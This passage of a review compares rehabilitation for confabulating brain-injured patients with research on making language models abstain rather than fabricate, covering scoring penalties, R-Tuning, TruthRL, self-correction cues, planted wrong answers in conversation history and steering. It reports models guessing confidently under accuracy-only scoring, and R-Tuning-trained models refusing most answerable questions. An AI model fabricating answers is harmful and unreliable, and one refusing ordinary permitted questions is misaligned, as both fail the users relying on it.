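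The eight clinicians whom Brooks interviewed tended to challenge confabulations at some times and go along with them at others. They warned that a challenge can upset patients and reinforce the false memory, especially in people who are badly disoriented or have little insight. Going along with the patient causes less distress but may do less to change the belief. Some clinicians preferred to build trust first and challenge confabulations later in rehabilitation, and one would start with the beliefs the patient held least firmly. The Granada treatment fits this advice fairly well. Its patients were at least three months past their injuries, and most of the errors they had to face concerned neutral material, such as a picture of a guitar, which are easier to admit than errors about one's own life, such as believing one still has a job.

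### Weaknesses of the trial

The researchers did not assign patients to groups at random. At first, the head of the neuropsychology department allocated them in sequence as they arrived. Some early waiting-list patients left hospital before they could finish treatment, so the researchers began assigning patients by where they lived. Patients from the city of Granada waited, and those from other towns and villages started treatment straight away. Under both methods, staff could predict which group a new patient would join, which could have influenced whom they enrolled. But the two groups had very similar scores at the start, and the researchers found no differences between patients who joined early and late.

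The trial's registry record, which appears in trials.co's *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation*, nevertheless lists the allocation as randomised. The record first appeared in August 2015, four months after the trial ended, and Triviño and colleagues acknowledge that they registered the trial after seeing the results. Because they did not register it in advance, readers cannot use the record to check whether the researchers changed their main measures to suit the findings.

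The researchers also analysed their data when they had six patients in each group, and then recruited more. Analysing results early can make a chance finding more likely if researchers stop once the results look good. This is a minor concern here because they had expected to need between six and ten patients per group, and they continued to ten even though their calculation suggested that a sample of four would be enough. The fall in confabulations was also very large, at nearly three standard deviations.

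A more serious problem is that the waiting patients received nothing in place of the treatment. The treated patients had nine meetings with an attentive therapist and a lot of practice at the kind of task used to measure progress. They also heard repeatedly that it was better not to answer than to guess. Any of these could have caused the improvement, so the trial cannot show that conclusive feedback did. Testing this would have required a second group that attended the same sessions and heard the same advice but saw no proof of their errors. The therapist also knew who was receiving treatment, and Triviño and colleagues do not describe an independent scorer.

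Evidence that the benefits last is weaker still. Triviño and colleagues state that the effect persisted beyond 18 months, but they tested only one patient at that point, who produced six confabulations. Another patient produced none at nine months. The three patients they tested at three months averaged 14.7 confabulations, compared with 8.1 for the whole treated group immediately after treatment. Their scores varied widely, so the higher average might reflect a relapse in one or two of them, or which patients came back.

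Publicity for the trial overstated its results. Universidad de Granada (2017), in *Un nuevo tratamiento neuropsicológico mejora la calidad de vida de pacientes*, announced that the 20 patients had stopped confabulating or were confabulating much less, but only 15 of them completed the treatment and took the tests afterwards.

### The replication

Triviño registered a replication with 57 participants, which ran from July 2015 to January 2018. According to its trials.co record, *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation*, confabulating patients received the same nine sessions. The two comparison groups, brain-injured patients who did not confabulate and healthy people, received no treatment.

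A larger sample would help show whether the improvement is reliable. However, the replication lacks the group of untreated confabulating patients that made the original trial informative. Any improvement in the treated patients could therefore be due to the treatment, practice or the brain's recovery. The comparison groups could show how close the patients came to normal performance, but not how they would have fared without the sessions. The record again lists the allocation as randomised, although researchers cannot randomly assign people to have a brain injury.

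The results do not appear to have been published. A 2026 copy of the record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study as completed but gives no outcomes. Related research from Granada has examined attention instead, including *Impaired attention mechanisms in confabulating patients* (Colás-Blanco, Chica and colleagues, 2023). *The role of the frontal lobe in attention and conscious perception processes* (2018), a doctoral thesis that Triviño co-supervised, compares confabulating patients with the same two kinds of comparison group. The confabulating patients had more trouble holding back a response when a task required them to do nothing. This difficulty would help to explain why patients guess when they could stay silent, but the research does not show whether nine sessions of feedback can correct it.

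## Training language models to abstain

The therapist in the Granada trial told her patients that not answering was better than guessing. Most tests of language models, by contrast, give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still fabricate and that the scoring has to change. Two training methods already reward abstention in some form. Both reduce wrong answers, but mostly by making the model answer fewer questions, which is not how the treated patients improved.

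### Why pretraining leads to guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to some false statements even if every sentence in the text were true. Their proof turns the model into a judge. The judge accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and rejects it otherwise. A model that makes a poor judge must also make false statements of its own:

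W ≥ 2J − V/E − δ.

W is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and J is its error rate when judging an even mix of true statements and random false ones. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements it could plausibly make. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

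Suppose the training text always states birthdays as definite dates, and the model has to name the birthday of someone the text never mentions. As a judge, the model can do no better than chance, so J is about 0.5 and 2J is about 1. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. Nearly every date the model gives will therefore be wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives a rough minimum for the rate of these errors. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who worked out that if 20% of the items in a sample appear once, about 20% of further items will be new. A pretrained model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training text appear exactly once. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text repeats them many times. Adding many "I don't know" replies to the text does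 not remove the problem, since the proof also covers text that contains them.

Researchers disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The disagreement seems to be partly about definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, which would include an abstention. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that models can abstain on those.

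### How accuracy scores reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop such errors. Kalai and colleagues think that fabrication survives this stage because developers choose their data, methods and models by scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below an answer judged fair despite factual errors.

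Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less than o4-mini.

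This example shows that ranking models by accuracy can be misleading. It does not show that benchmarks caused o4-mini to guess, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. Developers also often train models on the preferences of human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Training on those preferences could encourage fabrication however benchmarks are scored.

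### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. The expected score for giving that answer is

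p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is above 0. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

which simplifies to p > t.

If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

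With a penalty of 3, GPT-5-mini would score −46 points per 100 questions on the SimpleQA results above, and o4-mini would score −210. The penalty reverses their ranking, but a program that always said "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. Neither model was told about a penalty before answering.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer helps, but not enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, varying the penalty stated in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

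The same study shows how judging models by accuracy alone can discourage a useful remedy. The researchers had each model answer twice, and replaced the answer with an abstention if the two disagreed. They stated no penalty for errors in this part of the study. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, and correct ones from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change, even though the score rises from 43 to 52 per 100 questions if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one.

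The proposal has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, and the right threshold depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A better benchmark also has no effect unless developers train models to do well on it.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

An early training method changed the answers in the training data and left the scoring alone. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, first asked the model each training question and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. In the main version, they kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" after it if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant called R-Tuning-R, they replaced the answers to failed questions with phrases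 such as "It is not known". In both versions, they then fine-tuned the model on all the examples in the usual way.

R-Tuning-R is the version that trains abstention in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on 5,575 questions. The table gives results on 5,584 new questions about the same subjects and 13,974 about other subjects. The percentages for R-Tuning-R are calculated from the share of questions it answered and its accuracy on those.

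| LLaMA-13B on ParaRel | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects: original model | 41.5% | 58.5% | not counted |
| Same subjects: ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | not counted |
| Same subjects: R-Tuning-R | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| Other subjects: original model | 34.5% | 65.5% | not counted |
| Other subjects: ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 58.2% | not counted |
| Other subjects: R-Tuning-R | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

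For the original model and ordinary fine-tuning, the "wrong" column includes any abstentions, because Zhang and colleagues did not count them separately.

On familiar subjects, R-Tuning-R gave about nine tenths fewer wrong answers than the original model and only about three fewer correct answers per 100 questions. On the same subjects, it gave about 28 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than ordinary fine-tuning, but also about 28 fewer correct ones.

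The labels are probably part of the reason, because they came from the model's attempts before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better at this kind of question, so R-Tuning-R trained it to abstain on questions it might soon have learned to answer.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, R-Tuning-R reduced LLaMA-13B's correct answers from 41.4% to 24.4% on subjects from its training, but most of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The original model would have got only about 31% of the refused questions right, and picking at random from four options would get 25%.

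Later researchers have kept using the method. For instance, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that answer from retrieved documents.

### Reinforcement learning with three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, teach abstention by reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own graded answers. For each training question, the model generates a group of answers. A grader marks each one, and the reward r is +1 if it is correct, 0 if it is an abstention and −1 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

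A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Another term keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose a group contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The rewards are +1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25. The correct answer is 1.25 above the mean, the abstention is 0.25 above it, and the wrong answers are 0.75 below it. Training therefore encourages the abstention as well as the correct answer. If the grader had given −1 to everything except the correct answer, training would have discouraged the abstention as much as the wrong answers.

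With these rewards, an abstention scores above the group's mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The rewards match Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with t set to 0.5 and a penalty of 1.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on new CRAG questions and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets. "Accuracy reward" means the same training but with a reward of −1 for abstentions.

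| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, accuracy reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| **With documents** | | | |
| Llama, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
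| Llama, accuracy reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The accuracy reward provides the best evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument, because it differs from TruthRL only in how it treats abstentions. Without documents, Llama stopped abstaining altogether under the accuracy reward, and its wrong answers rose from 53% to 63%. Under TruthRL, they fell to about 21%. The accuracy reward produced about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions than TruthRL, but some of those were presumably lucky guesses.

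TruthRL was also much better than R-Tuning at choosing when to abstain. Without documents, the two methods made Llama abstain about equally often, but TruthRL left it with 11 more correct answers per 100 questions and 13 fewer wrong ones. The R-Tuning comparison marked a question as unknown only if 256 sampled answers were all wrong, which is stricter than the original method. Those labels stay fixed as the model changes, while TruthRL grades the model's current answers. When Wei and colleagues added the fixed labels to TruthRL, its results got slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels going out of date.

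A wrong answer in these tests can come from misreading a document rather than from fabrication. Another language model graded the answers, but the results on CRAG barely changed when the researchers tried three different graders.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns a, and right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, then answering pays when 2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. The experiment therefore tests three confidence thresholds, here for Llama on CRAG with documents:

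| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best because it gives the largest surplus of correct answers over wrong ones. But that measure is appropriate only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. If each error subtracted 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 3 points per 100 questions, and the model trained with a reward of 0 would score −2. Developers have to decide how harmful errors are before they can choose the reward.

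Another approach is to train the model to report its confidence, which could let users set their own thresholds. Wei and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that use reinforcement learning to do this.

### Abstaining on new kinds of question

A model that has learned to abstain on one set of questions may abstain too readily on others. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to the factual questions used in training. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. After TruthRL, it solved 84.6%, got 12.7% wrong and abstained on 2.7%. R-Tuning had evidently taught the model to say "I don't know" to almost any question in an unfamiliar form.

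This casts doubt on some of the original evidence for R-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave their models questions with no right answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented animal called a Leogoteo lives. LLaMA-13B declined at least 99% of them after R-Tuning-R, compared with 5% to 28% before. They take this as a sign that abstention is a general skill. However, the three test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The same method made LLaMA-13B refuse 70% of the answerable ParaRel questions on new subjects.

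*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, which used 20 datasets to evaluate 20 leading models of the time. The datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

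The scoring argument is a plausible explanation. Reasoning training often rewards only a correct final answer, so it doesn't reward a model for stopping to say that a problem has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but fail to act on it by abstaining.

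These results are for models from 2025, and the decline need not be permanent. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on nearly two thirds of SimpleQA questions. TruthRL's success on GSM8K is also encouraging, because it shows that the training did not make the model too cautious in mathematics. But every GSM8K problem has a solution, so the result does not show whether the model would notice an unsolvable one.

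### Do models gain correct answers, as the patients did?

TruthRL and the Granada treatment both mark every error and make silence acceptable. After an error, the therapist showed the patient the original item, whereas TruthRL gives the model only a lower reward.

The results also differ. After treatment, the patients answered about as often as before, but twice as accurately. Without documents, Llama went from answering 85% of questions to answering 52%. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 38% to 60%, but only because it withheld so many wrong ones. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than before, and Qwen gave about 4 fewer per 100 questions.

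The patients had the advantage of having just studied the material. A model with retrieved documents is in a more similar position. With documents, Llama's correct answers did rise, from 37.7% to 44.4%, but Qwen's fell by one point. Llama improved even more with the accuracy reward, which suggests that it gained correct answers by learning to use the documents rather than by learning to abstain.

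The patients seemed to have an unused ability to check their memories, and Wei and colleagues found something similar in Llama before any further training. When they sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, the model gave more correct answers, abstained more often and made fewer errors. The model therefore already had the information needed to avoid some errors, but a single answer did not make full use of it. Fine-tuning for accuracy alone then nearly eliminated the abstentions.

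The patient trial combined correcting errors with advising against guesses, and the experiments with models can also separate the two. When Llama answered without documents, penalising errors and silence equally led to more wrong answers. Wrong answers fell only when silence scored better than an error. If patients responded the same way, the advice would have been essential. But the patients did not become more silent, so if the advice helped, it probably did so by making them think longer before answering.

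## Cues to check an answer before giving it

If the Granada patients improved because they thought for longer before answering, they must have been able to check their memories all along. Several other treatments make the same assumption and prompt patients to use an ability they have stopped using. Engineers have tried something similar with language models by changing a model's instructions but not its weights.

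A cue to check an answer can only work if the person or model is able to check it. For models, that depends on the type of error. A model can often redo a sum, but it has nothing to check a birth date against if it never learned the date.

### Training a patient to catch himself

In 2000, Dayus and van den Broek described a 42-year-old man who was still confabulating six years after an aneurysm burst in his brain. He also swore a great deal. They thought he did both because he failed to monitor his own speech, so they predicted that learning to notice his swearing would make him confabulate less.

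Brooks describes training in which a therapist interviewed the man about familiar topics while he pressed a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed that he had made an error, such as swearing. The therapist also counted the errors, and at first praised him if his count came within 25% of the therapist's, and later only if it came within 10%. Because the praise depended on how closely the counts matched, he could have earned it without swearing any less.

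His average count of swear words fell from 324 to 70. His confabulatory outbursts fell from 5.65 a day to 0.15, or about one a week, and the improvement was still there three months later. Triviño and colleagues report 51 training sessions, while Brooks lists 46.

The study followed one man, with no comparison patient, and he also received medication and social support. But his confabulations had been stable for six years, so natural recovery is a less likely explanation than in most of the other case studies. A bigger doubt is whether his beliefs changed, because the researchers counted outbursts and he may have learned to keep some false beliefs to himself.

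### Three levels of awareness

DeLuca (1992) designed a broader programme for patients who confabulated after an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery. It builds up three kinds of awareness in turn:

- **Intellectual awareness** is understanding that one has an impairment. Schnider's retired psychiatrist would have had it if he could explain that his memory sometimes misled him about his job.
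- **Emergent awareness** is recognising a problem while it is happening. The psychiatrist might have stopped at the door of the therapy room and realised that he had no patients to see.
- **Anticipatory awareness** is expecting a problem before it occurs. He might have checked his calendar before telling anyone his plans for the day.

The evidence for the programme is weak. DeLuca described two men, and Brooks gave the study a quality score of 0.32 out of 1, the lowest of the thirteen studies in her review. One man's confabulations disappeared, and he learned to look for cues in his surroundings, but his treatment began only a month after his injury, so he might have recovered without it.

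A later case is more persuasive because the treatment came long after the injury. *Developing awareness of confabulation through psychological formulation* (Fish and Forrester, 2018) describes a 24-year-old man who was still acting on his confabulations three and a half years after a head injury. He and his family first worked with a psychologist to develop a shared explanation of his confabulations. He then learned to investigate his memories like Sherlock Holmes, using a checklist to separate real events from confabulated ones. After 18 weekly sessions, he was less confused and distressed, and he and his family reported that he confabulated less often. Brooks rated this study the highest of the thirteen, at 0.82, but the man was also attending a full rehabilitation programme.

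### Asking where a memory came from

The Granada therapist used a more specific cue when she asked patients whether they had seen, heard or imagined each item.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) summarises the theory that explains why such questions might help. Memories of perceived events tend to carry more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones tend to carry more traces of the thinking that produced them. A patient who recalls a dog therefore has to look for evidence, such as the colours of a picture or the effort of thinking up an animal. If he finds neither, he has a reason to doubt that the dog was on the list.

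Source errors roughly halved in the treated patients, but the trial did not test the questions separately from the feedback.

### Warnings and requests for confidence

The simplest cue for a model is an instruction not to guess. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain was enough to stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering questions they should have declined. The tests were small, with 50 questions in one and 100 in the other. Every question in the larger test called for an abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

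Giving a model time to think does not have the same effect. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, examines how models respond to short factual questions that they fail to answer correctly. Most of the open comparison models, and two of the three frontier models, guessed on almost all of these questions, even with high-effort thinking. The Jais 3 models usually abstained. The other models had the opportunity to check their answers, but their developers had evidently not got them to abstain when uncertain.

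Another kind of prompt asks the model how confident it is. *I-CALM* (2026) combines this request with a statement of what right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are worth, and with appeals to humility and truthfulness. The stated payoffs resemble Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, but they appear in the prompt rather than the benchmark. Their experiment suggests that stating the payoffs helps but is not enough.

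Stated confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Otherwise, a rule such as "answer only if you are 75% sure" will discard right answers along with wrong ones.

### A second look at the answer

A model can also review an answer after producing it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct their errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He planted the same error in one of two places. In one version it appeared in the user's message, and in the other it appeared in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. He measured the difference as a "blind spot":

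blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer / share corrected in the user's message).

Tsui found that 14 open models without reasoning training could usually correct errors in users' messages, but often did not correct the same errors in their own answers. Their average blind spot, the relative drop in correction rate, was 64.5%. For example, a model that corrected 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own answers would have a blind spot of 65%.

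When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached the right answer 79.3% of the time, up from 4.5%, with its reasoning mode switched off in both cases. Adding "Wait" is the closest parallel in a model to the Granada therapist's advice to think before answering.

Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets had none, while the medians in two large sets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Models trained on the ordinary sets had learned from polished answers that contained few corrected mistakes. Ownsworth and colleagues similarly criticised errorless learning for giving patients little practice at noticing mistakes. Reasoning models, which do get this practice, had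 little or no blind spot.

Most of these planted errors were in arithmetic or mathematics, where a model can work out the right answer again, so they are easier to check than fabricated facts. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made unprompted, in mathematics and in factual answers, and showed them to the models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats these figures as a minimum, since they cover only the errors that a model demonstrably had the knowledge to catch. It may not have known enough to catch the rest. His three main sets of questions also contain only wrong answers, so they do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

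For facts, it seems to work better to ask the question again from scratch and abstain if the two answers disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro. A model that invents a birth date will often invent a different one next time. A program compares the two answers, so the model doesn't have to find fault with its own.

### Testing whether models recognise their own words

A model reviewing a long conversation also needs to identify which claims it made itself. Ranjan and colleagues tested this ability in six open models with the kind of task psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, a variant of each trained to run at lower numerical precision, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

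In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to generate a second word to complete the pair. It then had to judge whether the second word was external (given to it) or internal (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. The word pairs came from an earlier experiment with people, who tended to mistake words they had imagined for words they had seen.

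The models first took the source test immediately after each pair. Every model identified all of its own words correctly, which was easy because the exchange was directly above the question. Results for supplied words varied, mainly because some models miscopied them. Gemma 3 12B, the smallest model, miscopied 63% of supplied words when it received all the instructions in one message, but only 10% when it received the steps over four turns. However, its source judgements were less accurate in the four-turn version, where it identified the source of only 53.5% of the 129 words it had copied correctly, compared with all 53 in the single-message version.

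In the delayed test, which was closer to a human memory experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before judging where the words had come from. In half the runs, it received feedback after each trial. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition, for 4,800 runs in all.

| Delayed test | Supplied words identified correctly | Self-generated words identified correctly | Average |
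|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without feedback, the models labelled 62% of their own words as supplied, so much of their apparent advantage in recognising supplied words rather than their own reflects a general tendency to answer "external". One version of Gemma 3 attributed all its own words to the outside source in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed the overall tendency but left average accuracy almost unchanged, so it mostly changed which errors the models made.

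The models behind these averages differed widely. Ranjan and colleagues calculated a score for how well each model could tell the two sources apart, regardless of any preference for one answer. A score of zero means performance at chance, and most models scored close to it without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception. On the shorter test, it scored 2.01 without feedback and 2.28 with it. Gemma 3 12B dropped to −0.95 with feedback, which means it systematically mistook each source for the other.

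Feedback also multiplied the odds that a model would miscopy a supplied word by 3.7, even though the feedback during the copying phase showed whether the copy was correct. The link between confidence and accuracy, already very weak after the delay, reversed. On the six-point scale, the models rated their correct judgements 0.06 points higher than their wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. The identity of the model predicted the rating far better than the correctness of the answer did.

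Even Llama 3.3, which became more accurate, gave misleading ratings. On the shorter test with feedback, a randomly chosen correct judgement would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to different levels of confidence for supplied and self-generated words. By contrast, the treated patients in Granada were unsure of their remaining confabulations.

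These results come from fairly small open models without reasoning training, tested on word pairs instead of facts. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, at the software's default. If the longer runs exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have been cut from the model's input. Feedback made the conversations longer, so some of its apparent harm may come from the extra text.

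### Why correction within a conversation may fail

The Granada therapist and Ranjan and colleagues both marked every error, but with very different results. One possible reason is that the therapist showed patients the original item again, while the models were told only whether they had been right or wrong. Since there were just two possible sources, a model told it was wrong could work out the right answer for that word, but not how to judge the next one. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that this may be why feedback shifted the models' confidence without making it more accurate.

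The patients may also have started with more ability, if they could already check their memories. Most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, so there was little ability for feedback to bring out. Llama 3.3, which could tell them apart from the start, did improve. This is only one model, but its improvement fits the idea that cues help when the ability already exists.

A fabrication also stays in the conversation as part of the text from which the model produces its next reply, although it does not alter the model's weights. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by planting wrong answers in earlier turns. On spatial-reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%.

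They also gave seven smaller models difficult multiple-choice science questions after five turns containing the same wrong answer. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated the planted answer 65% to 94% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced it only a third of the time. Their answers also became more uniform, as if the models had become more confident in the mistake. This looks a lot like the tendency to repeat one's own errors that Baddeley and Wilson proposed in amnesia.

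Nobody corrected the errors in these conversations, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about correction. A clear correction might well outweigh the error. But the error would still be in the text, and a user who argues with a model over several turns may add many repetitions of it.

Reasoning may reduce this problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes in long tasks when their context contains their earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that the effect disappears when models reason before each step. That evidence comes from simple lookups and sums, which a model can redo, so the result may not hold for fabricated facts.

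The Granada patients also had three weeks to form a lasting habit. Whatever a model picks up from corrections in a conversation is gone when the conversation ends, unless the developer saves it or uses it for further training.

This suggests checking a model's answer in a new conversation and presenting it there as someone else's claim. The model would not see its earlier errors, and Tsui's results suggest that it would be more likely to find fault with the answer. Tsui proposes a version in which one model passes its output to another. However, models also defer to users. In Nam and colleagues' spatial-reasoning test, a wrong answer suggested by the user lowered accuracy by 39%, so the prompt would need to ask the model to check the claim and not just to solve the problem. If neither model has learned the fact in question, such as a footballer's birth date, the second model will need a source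 where it can look it up.

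## Adjusting the familiarity signal by steering

Steering directly changes the internal activity that produces a model's answer, unlike a prompt to check that answer. The familiarity signal is the natural target for reducing fabrication. If a model invents a footballer's birth date because it treats the name as one it has facts about, lowering this signal should make it abstain.

Experiments largely support the idea that steering the familiarity signal changes whether a model answers. In one test, a researcher made a model decline every request to describe a famous athlete by pushing along one direction, and made it answer every question about athletes who never existed by pushing the opposite way. Clinicians have far less control over confabulation. Steering is difficult to target, though, because a useful remedy has to lower the signal only for names the model has no facts about.

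### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues first sorted names by what Gemma 2 could recall about them. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and prompted the model for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped names with exactly one right answer, because that answer could have been a lucky guess.

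They then looked at the residual stream at the last token of each name and recorded which SAE features were active. Each feature received a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

A known-entity feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For unknown-entity features, the score is the rate on unknown names minus the rate on known ones.

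A feature might score well on players only because it responds to something about basketball. To find more general features, the researchers scored each one separately on players, films, cities and songs, and ranked it by its lowest score. A feature with 0.7 on all four types would rank above one with 0.95 on three types and 0.2 on songs. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

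The best features were in the middle layers. The leading known-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the leading unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, a test that does not depend on labels derived from the model's own answers. Unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and known-entity features less often.

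### Steering Gemma 2 in both directions

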